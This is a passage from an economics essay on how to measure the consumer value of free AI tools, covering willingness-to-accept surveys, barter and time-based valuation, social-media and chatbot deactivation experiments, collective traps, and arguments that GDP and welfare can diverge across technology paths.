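Without a cap, the mean is infinite. At high prices, multiplying the offer by ten reduces the share who refuse by a factor of only about 2.6. Each tenfold price range is ten times as wide as the one before but only about 2.6 times lower, so it adds almost four times as much area under the curve, and the total grows without limit. This happens whenever b is 1 or less, just as a demand curve with an elasticity of 1 or less at every price gives an infinite surplus.

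The survey contains no information about values above $500 a month, so any estimate of them depends on the fitted curve. The curve fits poorly even at $500, where it predicts that 18% of people will refuse, but only 12% did. The true share of people with very high values may therefore be smaller than the curve implies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, and it is in the sense that some users surely value AI at more than $500 a month. But the $172 billion total depends mainly on the choice of cap.

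For Facebook, the researchers used the median to avoid this problem. The same method would have put the AI total for March 2026 at about $16 billion a year, compared with $102 billion for Facebook in 2017. A median doesn't represent everyone, so $16 billion is probably much too low. Still, AI looks more valuable than Facebook only because the researchers used a different average. A better survey would include offers of several thousand dollars and report how the total changes with the cap. The rise in the median is probably the more reliable result, because it doesn't depend on where the researchers set the cap.

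### Can we trust the answers?

In the AI survey, nobody had to give up anything or received the money on offer. Evidence from Facebook suggests that this makes the values too low, even though people often exaggerate what they would pay when nothing is at stake. Brynjolfsson (2025) reported in a conference presentation, *GDP-B*, that people wanted more money to leave Facebook when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. The research covered 13 countries. Participants had a one in 50 chance that their choice would count, and about 400 people deactivated their accounts for money.

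It is unclear whether AI would follow the same pattern. A real experiment would be hard to run, because researchers can see whether someone has logged in to Facebook but not whether she has opened a different chatbot or read an AI summary in her search results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias is likely to be similar in each survey, so changes between surveys are more informative than the levels. That is reasonable for surveys a few months apart, but less so over ten years.

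The survey also measures willingness to accept, which usually exceeds willingness to pay. The economists chose it because users already have the tools, and it is a sensible measure of what people would lose if AI disappeared. But some people ask for a large payment simply because they dislike giving up what they have, so their answers may be a poor measure of how much better off they became when they got it. Asking what people would pay if all free versions disappeared would give a useful lower figure. Current subscriptions can't provide that figure because subscribers pay for something better than the free version.

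Use at work creates a risk of counting the same benefit twice. Almost half of the people surveyed used AI for their jobs. If a freelance translator earns an extra $400 a month because AI lets her take on more work, that income is already in GDP. It also raises the amount she would need to be paid to give up AI, so if GDP-B adds that full amount, it counts the $400 again. But if AI makes a clerk's day less tiring without changing his pay or output, GDP doesn't include that benefit. The survey can't separate these cases, but researchers could do so by asking about personal use and use at work separately, and by asking workers how much of the benefit is extra income.

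The question also covers all AI tools at once, which is right for estimating what AI as a whole is worth. If ChatGPT alone disappeared, most of its users could switch to Gemini or Claude and would lose little. Valuing each chatbot separately and adding up the results gives too low a total, because each value assumes that the others are still available. For goods that people use together, adding up separate values gives too high a total. If a phone is useless without a data plan, someone may want $100 to give up either one, but would want the same $100 to give up both.

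Early estimates from these surveys differ widely. Brynjolfsson reported a median value of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. In July 2025, the median for all AI tools was about $3. Losing every AI tool can't be a smaller loss than losing one of them, so much of the difference must come from who took part or how the researchers asked. Brynjolfsson described the early findings as very preliminary.

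A harder problem is that people's answers depend on what else is available at the time. Suppose a free forum where volunteers answer programming questions is worth $8 a month to a student, and then a free chatbot worth $10 a month arrives. If the forum is still running, the student would give up the chatbot for $2, which is how much better off it has made her. But if everyone has moved to the chatbot and the forum has closed, she will want $10. GDP-B would then add $10, although she is only $2 better off than before. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* makes a related objection, that GDP-B values only some goods and so misses cases where the benefit from others has shrunk.

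Multiplying a month's value by twelve to get a year's value is a further approximation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that people would want more than twelve times as much to go without AI for a year as for a month, since they can put off some tasks for a month but not for longer. For Facebook, though, experiments with hypothetical choices found that a year of access was worth only about ten times as much as a month.

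Even a perfect survey would measure only what people choose, which may not be what makes them better off. Some people who stay off Facebook for a month report feeling better, including people who wanted to be paid to leave. Adding up dollar values also gives more weight to people with more money.

### What free AI costs to provide

National accountants can also value free services by treating them as barter, as Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026) do in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a BEA working paper. A television channel gives viewers a programme, and in return they watch its advertisements. A company with a free chatbot gives people answers in return for the chance to sell them the paid version.

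No money changes hands in this trade, so the economists value the content at what it costs to produce. They estimate that cost from advertising revenue for most media, and for free AI tools they use what it costs to provide them as marketing. Free content used by a business counts as an input to the firm's products and adds nothing directly to GDP, while content used by a household counts as consumption and raises GDP.

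Nakamura and colleagues find that counting all free content would have raised real growth by 0.09 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022, and by 0.22 points a year between 2022 and 2025. They think AI probably explains the increase. Free content was still a small part of the economy, but its price was falling fast. They estimate that the price of AI content fell 41% a year relative to prices in general, so the quantity grew much faster than the spending.

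That figure is close to the 40% that Zhu found for AI models, but the agreement means little. Zhu compared posted prices with test scores. Nakamura and colleagues averaged two indexes, one for cloud computing and one based on the growth of AI training datasets. Those datasets were doubling every eight months, and the second index treats this as the price halving every eight months. But a model trained on twice as much data isn't necessarily twice as useful. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their results rely on strong assumptions about prices.

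### The time people spend

A third approach values free services by the time people spend on them. In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006), Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow valued an hour of leisure at about what a person could have earned in it, so people with higher wages give up more money for each hour online. They estimated a demand curve for the internet by comparing how much time people with different wages spent on it. They put the surplus at around 2% of what people could earn if they worked all the time, or several thousand dollars a year for each user.

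The triangle formula works here too, with the value of time in place of spending. If a man spends five hours a month with a chatbot and could earn $20 an hour, that time is worth $100. If a 1% rise in the value of his time would cut his use by 2%, his surplus is $100 divided by 4, or $25.

His gain is less than $100, because he could have spent those hours on something else he enjoys. The difference can be large. For Facebook, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that 240 hours a year at $20 an hour comes to $4,800 per user, or almost $970 billion in total. Their choice experiment gave $102 billion, because people subtract the value of what they would otherwise do with that time before they name a price.

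The hourly rate used to value people's time also makes a big difference. Nakamura and colleagues estimated that Americans spent 76 billion hours in 2016 making amateur content for the internet, such as posts and videos. This content was worth $2.5 trillion at a professional programmer's pay, but only $113 billion at $1.48 an hour, the value of the programmes that television viewers get for each hour of advertisements.

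The main weakness of the time-based approach for AI is that a good tool can save time. Suppose the man's chatbot improves, so that it does in one hour what used to take five. The company's cost of serving him also falls, from $3 a month to $1, and he would now want $60 rather than $40 to give it up.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What he would accept to give it up | $40 | $60 |
| What it costs the company to serve him | $3 | $1 |
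| His surplus by the time-based formula | $25 | $5 |

He is better off, but only the first figure goes up. The barter method might still record growth if its price index captured the improvement, but the time-based formula would record a large loss. It would also wrongly record a gain from a chatbot that kept him talking for hours without helping him.

The three methods give very different totals because they measure different things. The barter method fits the rules of GDP, and Nakamura and colleagues say they are not trying to measure welfare. The method would give the same value to two chatbots that cost the same to run, even if one was useless. Time can be a fair guide to the value of entertainment, because people usually want more hours of it. Choice experiments are the best suited to judging whether free AI has made people better off, because they are the only method in which researchers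 ask users directly what they would lose. But on the current evidence, AI chatbots could be worth less than $90 billion a year to Americans or several times that.

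## What if people choose things that do not make them better off?

Choice experiments measure how much people want something. To treat those measurements as gains in welfare, economists have to assume that people want what is good for them and that one person's use doesn't harm anyone else. Economists have tested both assumptions for social media, and researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI.

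### Paying people to leave Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The figures below come from the paper's first version (2019). The economists recruited 2,844 users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180. Among the 58% who wanted less than $102, the economists paid a randomly chosen group $102 to leave and used the rest for comparison. They checked profile pages and found that more than 90% of the paid group had left.

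Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their views on policy became less polarised. They also reported being slightly happier, more satisfied with life, and less depressed and anxious. The overall improvement was 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The economists put this at 25–40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as therapy.

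So people had asked for money to give up something that was making them feel slightly worse. If they had misjudged what life without Facebook would be like, a month away should have lowered their price. The economists asked both groups, before and after the four weeks, how much they would want to be paid to stay off for another month. Time away lowered the price by 13% relative to the comparison group, so someone who had wanted $80 would now want about $70.

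On one reading, people overvalue Facebook because of habit or ignorance, so consumer surplus counts some of the harm as a benefit. Most of the people who left Facebook agreed that leaving had been good for them. Several weeks later, the group that had left was still using the Facebook app 23% less than the comparison group.

The other reading is that people knew roughly what they were doing. After a month without Facebook, they still wanted 87% of the original price to stay away, perhaps because they cared about things that well-being questions don't cover, such as following the news. At $180 each for four weeks, paying Facebook's 172 million American users to stay away would have taken about $400 billion a year, or about $350 billion after subtracting 13%. The $102 billion in GDP-B is lower because it uses a median, and a smaller one. The 2019 version called any such bias "likely minor"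 compared with the surplus, while the 2020 version stressed that the usual measures may overstate the surplus.

The results fit both readings, but they provide little evidence about the people who value Facebook most. Anyone who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook did not have to, and these users probably account for most of the total value. The experiment also did not test what would happen if everybody left, because most of the participants' friends stayed on Facebook.

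### Would students pay for everyone to quit?

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students valued leaving alone, leaving when the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave, and having all the participants leave together. Their choices could count for real money. The averages for current users were:

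| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leave when others have offers to leave too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The economists call a product a trap when people use it but would prefer that it didn't exist. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 students can use an app, and each student's gain or loss compared with a world without the app is as follows:

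| | Nobody else uses it | Everyone else uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Student stays off | $0 | −$30 |
| Student uses it | $5 | −$10 |

Each student is better off using the app whatever the others do, so they all use it. As a result, each is $10 worse off than if the app had never existed. A student who quit alone would be $30 worse off, so she would want $20 to quit. An economist who adds up these $20 amounts for all 100 students finds a surplus of $2,000, but the group has lost $1,000 compared with never having had the app.

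The two ways of valuing a product are related by

surplus from quitting alone = value of the product's existence − value of staying off while others use it

In the example, $20 = −$10 − (−$30). For TikTok, $55 and −$24 imply that being the only one off the app costs the average user $79 over four weeks. The $55 includes this cost, even though TikTok caused it. Companies can therefore raise the measured surplus by making life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green and so mark out people who don't own an iPhone.

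Students might also want to switch off the apps because they dislike technology companies. To check this, the economists repeated the experiment with map apps, which people use mostly for themselves, and found that students put a positive value on having those apps exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, add that students who didn't use TikTok or Instagram would pay even more than users to have everyone leave. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

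The evidence that some kind of trap exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and college students may care unusually much about what their classmates are doing. The answers also don't fully agree. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%.

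A product can also become more valuable when other people use it. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) put the average value of a platform at $78 to $101 a month in experiments with almost 20,000 American users, and part of that value came from their connections to other users. A high value does not rule out a trap, because people value those connections more when everyone they know has moved to the platform.

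Traps are hard to leave even with help from the law. *Why Bans Fail*, a May 2026 brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, reports that about a quarter of Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with their country's social media ban. Two-thirds would have had to do so before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

People who use chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on it emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, sociable and dependent they had been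 at the start.

The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a divorce might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more without either causing the other. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links heavier companion use on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, to lower well-being and less contact with people, but it is also observational.

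Trials with a better comparison have found less harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

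In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's personality affects its users. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by directly changing its internal activity. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had a single conversation.

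At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Yet people grew sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. Much of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it may partly have been a reaction to the trial ending. The warm versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health.

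This gap between wanting and liking is a problem for choice experiments. If economists asked these users how much money they would accept to give up the chatbot, the amount might rise with their attachment even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

The closest AI equivalent of the Facebook experiment is a trial from November 2026. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants on their browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person, while their working time did not change significantly. But their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly either.

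Most of these people had used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for company. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If so, a chatbot can reduce contact between people just by being good at answering questions. A person who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap saves time, but may miss a chat with the neighbour she would otherwise have asked.

The different results may be consistent, because giving someone ten minutes a day with a new chatbot probably changes less than removing a tool they have relied on for years. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, though not among those who used it for more time each day. The two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely two weeks after the trial, but only 442 people answered that survey.

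All the participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who valued it more than that. They also knew whether they had given it up for a day or two weeks, which may have affected their answers. The trial gives some reason to think AI displaces human contact, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without AI. A useful next step would be to ask people their price before and after a longer break, as Allcott and colleagues did.

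### Contests that cancel out

AI can also create a trap when people use it to compete for something that only some of them can have. Suppose 100 people apply for ten identical jobs, each worth $2,000 more to them than their next best option. Each applicant has a 10% chance of getting one. An AI service that writes better applications costs $20 and would raise one applicant's chance to 15% if nobody else used it. The extra five percentage points are worth $100 to her, so she buys it.

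Once every applicant has bought the AI service, each one's chance of getting a job is 10% again. Suppose that chance would fall to 5% for anyone who stopped using it. Each applicant would then pay up to $100 for the service, so the measured surplus is $80 each, or $8,000 in total. But the same number of people get jobs as before, and the applicants have spent $2,000 between them. If the AI also saves each of them an hour of writing, that real gain could be worth more than the $20. Employers could lose, though, if good and bad candidates now send equally polished letters.

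The best evidence of such a contest comes from schools. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription for their teenage child. Parents would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, when 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than when 20% did. Follow-up experiments found no evidence that wider use made parents think the AI was better, which suggests that they were worried about their children falling behind.

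The economists also told some parents about an experiment in which students who had used AI freely did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. This made parents more pessimistic about what AI does to students' skills, and raised the share who would prefer a world where no students used AI from 44% to 57%, but it hardly changed what they would pay for AI. These parents may be rational, since a father who thinks AI harms learning may still buy it if his daughter has to compete with classmates who use it.

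Students who learn more are better off even if their class rank doesn't change, so if AI teaches well, parents could be wrong to want it banned. But the study shows that demand for AI can rise simply because other people are using it. Some of the increase in the median value of AI between July 2025 and March 2026 could have the same cause.

The $172 billion estimate of what AI tools are worth to Americans comes from asking users how much they would want to be paid to give up the tools while everyone else keeps them. The estimate is too high if other people's AI use harms those who go without, and too low if it helps them. Economists could improve it by also asking how much people would pay, or want to be paid, for everyone in their school or profession to stop using AI.

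### When AI changes what people want

All these methods compare lives by what people want, which works less well if AI changes their wants. For example, before the man who comes to prefer an AI companion to his old friends tried it, he would have paid $100 a month to avoid ending up with the companion and without his friends. Five years later, he would go back only if someone paid him $100 a month. The same change in his life has made him worse off by his old tastes and better off by his new ones.

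People can also get used to a loss by ceasing to want what they lost. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences, and compared them to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A translator whose work disappears might stop caring about translation and no longer ask for anything to make up for losing it. That may be a healthy way to cope, but she may still have lost something.

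One option is to judge by people's earlier tastes. This prevents a company from making its product look good by changing what its users want. But people often change their minds because they have learned something. Someone who expected to hate city life may move to a city and love it, and it would be odd to insist that he is worse off. Children who grow up with AI will also have no earlier tastes to judge by.

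Judging by later tastes respects what people now think of their own lives, and surveys of current users apply this standard automatically. But by this standard, anything that makes people dependent on it will look good, and the translator's loss would stop counting as soon as she got used to it.

Many economists and philosophers would rather ask what people would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly. The second price in the Facebook experiment comes close to this, because people gave it after living both with and without Facebook. But people can't learn from a month away what ten years without an AI companion would be like, and using one for that long may change them too much to judge it neutrally.

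Somebody also has to decide what counts as being informed, which can lead to paternalism, or overruling people's judgment about their own lives for their own good. A psychologist might say that the man would go back to his friends if he really understood what he had lost. If he has tried both lives and disagrees, she may be replacing his values with her own.

When people's earlier tastes, later tastes and the tastes they would have if they were informed give different answers about whether they are better off, it is more honest to report each answer than to pick one and call it welfare. Collective traps are easier to judge because economists don't have to overrule what people say they want. For example, a student may say she would pay to have everyone, including herself, leave TikTok.

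## Could GDP growth slow while life improves quickly?

Real GDP could be a poor guide to whether AI had made people better off, even if everyone chose what was best for them and statisticians knew the price, quantity and quality of every good. This is because people divide their spending differently as they get richer. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that new technology could make life much better while slowing measured growth.

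### When real GDP does track welfare

Chain-weighted growth matches growth in welfare if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that if prices stay the same, people divide their budget among goods in the same proportions no matter how rich they are. Someone who spends 30% of a $20,000 budget on food would also spend 30% of a $2 million budget on it.

When people have tastes like these, economists can give any collection of goods a score, U, that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. A doubled score means that people are as well off as if they had twice as much of everything, not that they are twice as happy.

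People get the most from their money when the last dollar they spend on each good adds the same amount to U. Prices are then proportional to what one more unit of each good adds. Because U doubles when everything doubles, the goods' contributions at those prices add up to exactly U, so 1% more food raises U by 1% times food's share of spending. Adding up all the goods gives

growth in U = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ

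This is the formula for chain-weighted real growth. The order in which goods improve can't affect the total, because U depends only on how much of each good people end up with.

Real GDP growth can depend on the order in which goods become more plentiful if preferences aren't homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending differently as their incomes rise, even at the same prices. For example, people might spend 10% of their money on music while food is scarce and 30% once food is plentiful. A 20% increase in the supply of music would then add 2% to real GDP if it came before food improved, but 6% if it came afterwards. With homothetic preferences, an opposite difference in what food adds would cancel this one out, but with other preferences it may not. Real GDP then depends on the route the economy took as well as on what people now have, which economists call path dependence.

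Nobody's preferences are homothetic, meaning that the share of spending on each good stays the same as income rises. A billionaire spends a far smaller share on food than a poor family does. Better data can't solve this problem. Trammell points out that even perfect surveys of the kind behind GDP-B would fully account for new and free goods only if everyone had the same homothetic preferences. Indices that combine real consumption with health or leisure have the same weakness.

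### Food and string quartets

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) imagine an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and once people have a reasonable supply, it grows by 1% a year. People can gain only so much from eating more food or hearing more music in a day. As food becomes plentiful, its relative price falls by more than its quantity rises, so people spend a growing share of their money on quartets.

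The table shows one version of this economy, starting in the year when people spend half their money on each good. In this version, whenever the quantity of food doubles relative to the quantity of quartets, spending on quartets doubles relative to spending on food.

| Years later | Share of spending on quartets | Real GDP growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 18 | 67% | 2.3% |
| 36 | 80% | 1.8% |
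| 54 | 89% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% |

Over the first 54 years, real GDP roughly triples. If nobody had invented quartets, it would have grown fourteenfold, but people would have had the same amount of food and no music.

This problem is separate from the surplus that price indexes leave out when a new good goes on sale. Growth would still fall towards 1% even if the first quartets were so expensive that nobody bought any, and there was therefore no surplus to leave out.

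Now suppose that after those 54 years the quartets disappear, leaving people with only food. They have exactly what they would have had if quartets had never existed, but real GDP is less than a quarter of what it would have been in that case. Quartets added little to GDP when they were new because people spent little on them, but losing them lowers GDP a lot because people had come to spend most of their money on them.

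Path dependence can also arise without new goods, when tastes change. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, simulate a version of the Covid-19 recession in which people's tastes change before businesses lose workers and return to normal before businesses regain them. They find that real consumption could then end up as much as 6% higher than before the pandemic, even though every price and quantity is back where it started.

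### Everything becomes free, but growth stays the same

Trammell's most extreme example is a model in which every good eventually becomes free. He compares it to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books instead.

The model has an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free on a different date. A good's price is proportional to the time left until that date, and no one can gain more than a limited amount from any one good. Given their budget, people start buying each good one year before it becomes free. The table shows how four of these goods contribute to growth at a given moment.

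| Time until the good is free | Growth in quantity, annual rate | Spending on it, relative to the average good | Growth × relative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 464% | 0.863 | 400% |
| 6 months | 289% | 1.386 | 400% |
| 5 weeks | 434% | 0.921 | 400% |
| 4 days | 2,171% | 0.184 | 400% |

As a good gets close to being free, people consume rapidly growing quantities of it but spend less and less on it. The two effects cancel exactly, so real GDP always grows by 400% a year. The particular number isn't important, since growth would be 2% a year if people started buying each good 200 years before it became free. Meanwhile, people can enjoy more and more goods in unlimited quantities.

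Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) gets a similar result from milder assumptions. In its model, new goods arrive at a constant rate, each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and very old goods take only a limited share of spending. Real GDP then grows at a steady percentage rate, even though neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any single good does. So the fairly constant growth rate of American GDP per person since about 1830 doesn't show that technology improved at a constant rate.

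### Comparing countries and comparing futures

Trammell accepts that real GDP per person is a good guide to living standards in the comparisons people usually make, between countries and between decades. But he argues that we can infer little from this about which of several possible technological futures would be best.

He illustrates this with a world in which a country might invent any number of goods. If it invents only one, output of that good grows by 5% a year. If it invents five, it has to divide its researchers among them, and output of each grows by 1% a year. People are better off with more kinds of goods, so the best future has the slowest growth. In every possible future, though, richer countries can afford more of every good, and people have more in later decades than in earlier ones. Someone who looked only at this world's history would conclude that faster growth was always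 better.

Real GDP will probably be a fairly good guide to whether people are better off than before, since that compares two dates in the same history. It is less reliable for judging whether they are better off than they would have been without AI, which compares two different technological paths. Even if economists could calculate exactly what GDP would have been without AI, people might be worse off on the path with higher GDP.

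The examples show that this can happen, but not that it happens often. They assume that output of new goods grows more slowly than output of old ones, which isn't true of many new goods. Output of computer chips, for example, has grown much faster than output of concerts. Trammell gives two reasons to expect slow growth in new goods even so. Researchers have to spread their efforts over more products, and producers who learn by doing learn slowly while they make only a few units. He believes that GDP and prosperity are only weakly related across possible futures 20 or more years ahead. He doesn't try to prove this, because a proof would require agreement on how likely each future is.

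### Is this just Baumol's cost disease?

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take a growing share of spending, which slows growth in the whole economy. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease. A barber, for example, takes about as long over each haircut as barbers did a century ago, so haircuts have become expensive compared with factory goods.

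Trammell and Jones themselves describe the quartets as a case of Baumol's cost disease, so the objection is partly right. But Baumol was concerned with goods that already exist. If AI could do every job, including the barber's, it might end the cost disease for all of today's goods. Growth could still be slow if AI also led to new goods whose output grew slowly at first, and newer goods kept replacing them.

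When Baumol's cost disease slows GDP growth, whether the slowdown is misleading depends on why people spend more on slow-growing services such as music. If people always wanted food and music in fixed proportions, a slow-growing supply of string quartets would hold back their living standards, and the fall in chain-weighted growth would be accurate. The fall is misleading when people turn to quartets because they are richer and already have enough food.

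### Would full automation make GDP explode anyway?

The main argument that GDP growth would speed up is based on robots that can make everything, including more robots. If each robot can build A robots a year, and people use a fraction s of that capacity to make new ones, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A. If A is 2 and s is a quarter, the number of robots and real GDP both grow by 50% a year. If technology keeps raising A, growth keeps speeding up. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why machines couldn't eventually do at least as well.

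A related argument is that if robots did everything people do 100 times as fast, a thousand years of progress would take ten. The model in which everything becomes free supports this, because measured growth would be 100 times as high if each good became free in a hundredth of the time. The model shows that GDP growth can stay the same despite explosive growth in individual goods, but not that it would stay the same if the whole economy sped up.

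Trammell finds both arguments strong but not conclusive. The calculation with robots assumes homothetic preferences, and if preferences aren't homothetic, growth could be faster or slower. The argument from speed assumes that robots would follow the path people would have taken, but they might instead invent many new goods whose output grows slowly. Some research may also have to happen in sequence, however many robots are available.

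He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply will permanently hold growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. His examples include natural beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. If nothing does, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth will still peak at no more than ten times today's rate. Together these give a one-in-two chance (⅓ + ⅔ × ¼) of a peak at or below ten times today's rate, which makes ten times his median forecast. These are one economist's guesses, but they show he expects growth to speed up, though he thinks it could slow down.

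GDP growth held back in this way would be a poor measure of progress. Trammell points out that a government could restore explosive GDP growth by banning human labour and beach rentals. Spending on these slow-growing goods would drop to zero, so they would no longer pull down the average growth rate. But people would be worse off, because they would have lost things they wanted.

### Fixed prices are not the answer

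One way to avoid path dependence is to value every year's output at the prices of a single year. Real GDP would then depend only on what the economy produced, but it could be a terrible measure of welfare. Trammell imagines somebody turning the oceans into orange juice. At $2 a litre, the juice would be worth more than ten million times the world's annual output, although people could drink only a tiny fraction of it. If AI makes one good almost unlimited, GDP at old prices will soar, whether or not people have much use for the extra supply.

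Using prices from after the change causes the opposite problem. Orange juice would be free, so it would be valued at zero, even for people who could never afford it before.

### Correcting for changes in spending

Baqaee and Burstein replace real GDP growth with a measure of how much people's resources in the earlier year would have had to grow to make them as well off as they are in the later year, judged by their later tastes. Resources here means income for a household, and labour, capital and other inputs for a whole economy.

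The answer depends on why spending changed. In a hypothetical economy, productivity grows by 3% a year in manufacturing and 1% in services, and the share of spending on services rises steadily from 40% to 80%. Overall productivity grows by 2.2% a year when weighted by the original shares and by 1.4% when weighted by the final ones. Chain-weighting gives an average of 1.8%. If people spent more on services only because services had become relatively expensive, 1.8% is correct. If the only reason was that people had become richer or their tastes had changed, the correct figure is 1.4% judged by their later tastes and 2.2% judged by their earlier ones.

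Baqaee and Burstein applied this to 61 American industries between 1947 and 2014:

| Weights | Total productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Each industry's share in 1947 | 78% |
| Shares updated every year | 60% |
| Each industry's share in 2014 | 46% |

Judged by the tastes of 2014, the true figure is 60% if changes in relative prices caused all of the changes in spending, 46% if higher incomes or new tastes did, and in between if both played a part. Judged by the tastes of 1947, it could be as high as 78%. To narrow the range, economists need to know productivity growth and spending in each industry, and how readily people and firms switch between goods when prices change. They don't need to measure directly how spending depends on income.

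Over 67 years, the difference between 60% and 46% is only about 0.15 percentage points a year. The problem can be larger for individual products. In American shopping data from 2004 to 2019, mostly for groceries and household goods, Baqaee and Burstein found that products tended to become more expensive as people came to want them more. Judged by 2019 tastes, ordinary price indexes understated inflation by about 1 percentage point in the final year and 4.3 points over the whole period. This estimate assumes shoppers switch readily between similar products.

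Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, do not need to know how readily people switch between goods. They use surveys of what households at different incomes buy, and the prices of those goods, to calculate how inflation differs between poorer and richer households each year. They use these differences to work out, year by year, what it would cost at one year's prices to live as well as people did in another. The method assumes that households with the same income would make the same choices, although it can allow for differences such as age.

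Jaravel and Lashkari found that between 1955 and 2019, prices rose by about 875% for the poorest American households and 700% for the richest. Luxuries had become cheaper relative to necessities. The average household in 1955 was poorer and spent a larger share of its budget on necessities, which were relatively cheap at the time, so it was better off than the usual figures imply. At 2019 prices, the usual method understates the 1955 household's consumption by 11.5%, and correcting this lowers estimated consumption growth from 2.07% to 1.89% a year.

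At 1955 prices, the correction raises growth instead. In Jaravel and Lashkari's example of burgers and mobile phones, people wanted phones more as they got richer, just when phones were becoming cheap, so an extra dollar improved their lives more than the usual figures suggest. Both results are correct because they measure the same change using different years' prices. Anyone who reports a corrected growth rate therefore has to say which year's prices it uses.

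### What happens when new goods arrive?

These corrections are small compared with the gaps in Trammell's examples, but that doesn't refute him, because the corrections largely leave out new goods. Jaravel and Lashkari's theory assumes a fixed list of products whose prices change smoothly. Baqaee and Burstein's main results also assume that economists know every price.

Baqaee and Burstein offer a formula for new goods, which extends Feenstra's correction for variety. It requires economists to judge why people didn't buy a good before. If nobody could buy it, its arrival is a gain. If it was on sale but nobody wanted it, people have gained only if it has become cheaper relative to other goods. An AI companion might partly fit both cases. The formula also assumes that people can make up for the lack of a new good with enough of the old ones.

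No amount of money can make up for the lack of some goods. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. If no number of horses could make its people as well off as an ordinary person today, no increase in their income could either. Horii makes the same point about life 200 years ago. Nobody could buy effective treatment for most diseases then, so someone might refuse to go back however much money they had. If we measured the gain since then by how much money that person would need to accept going back, it would be infinite. But a future with one new life-saving drug and a future with a hundred could both count as infinite gains, so we couldn't use this measure to tell which was better.

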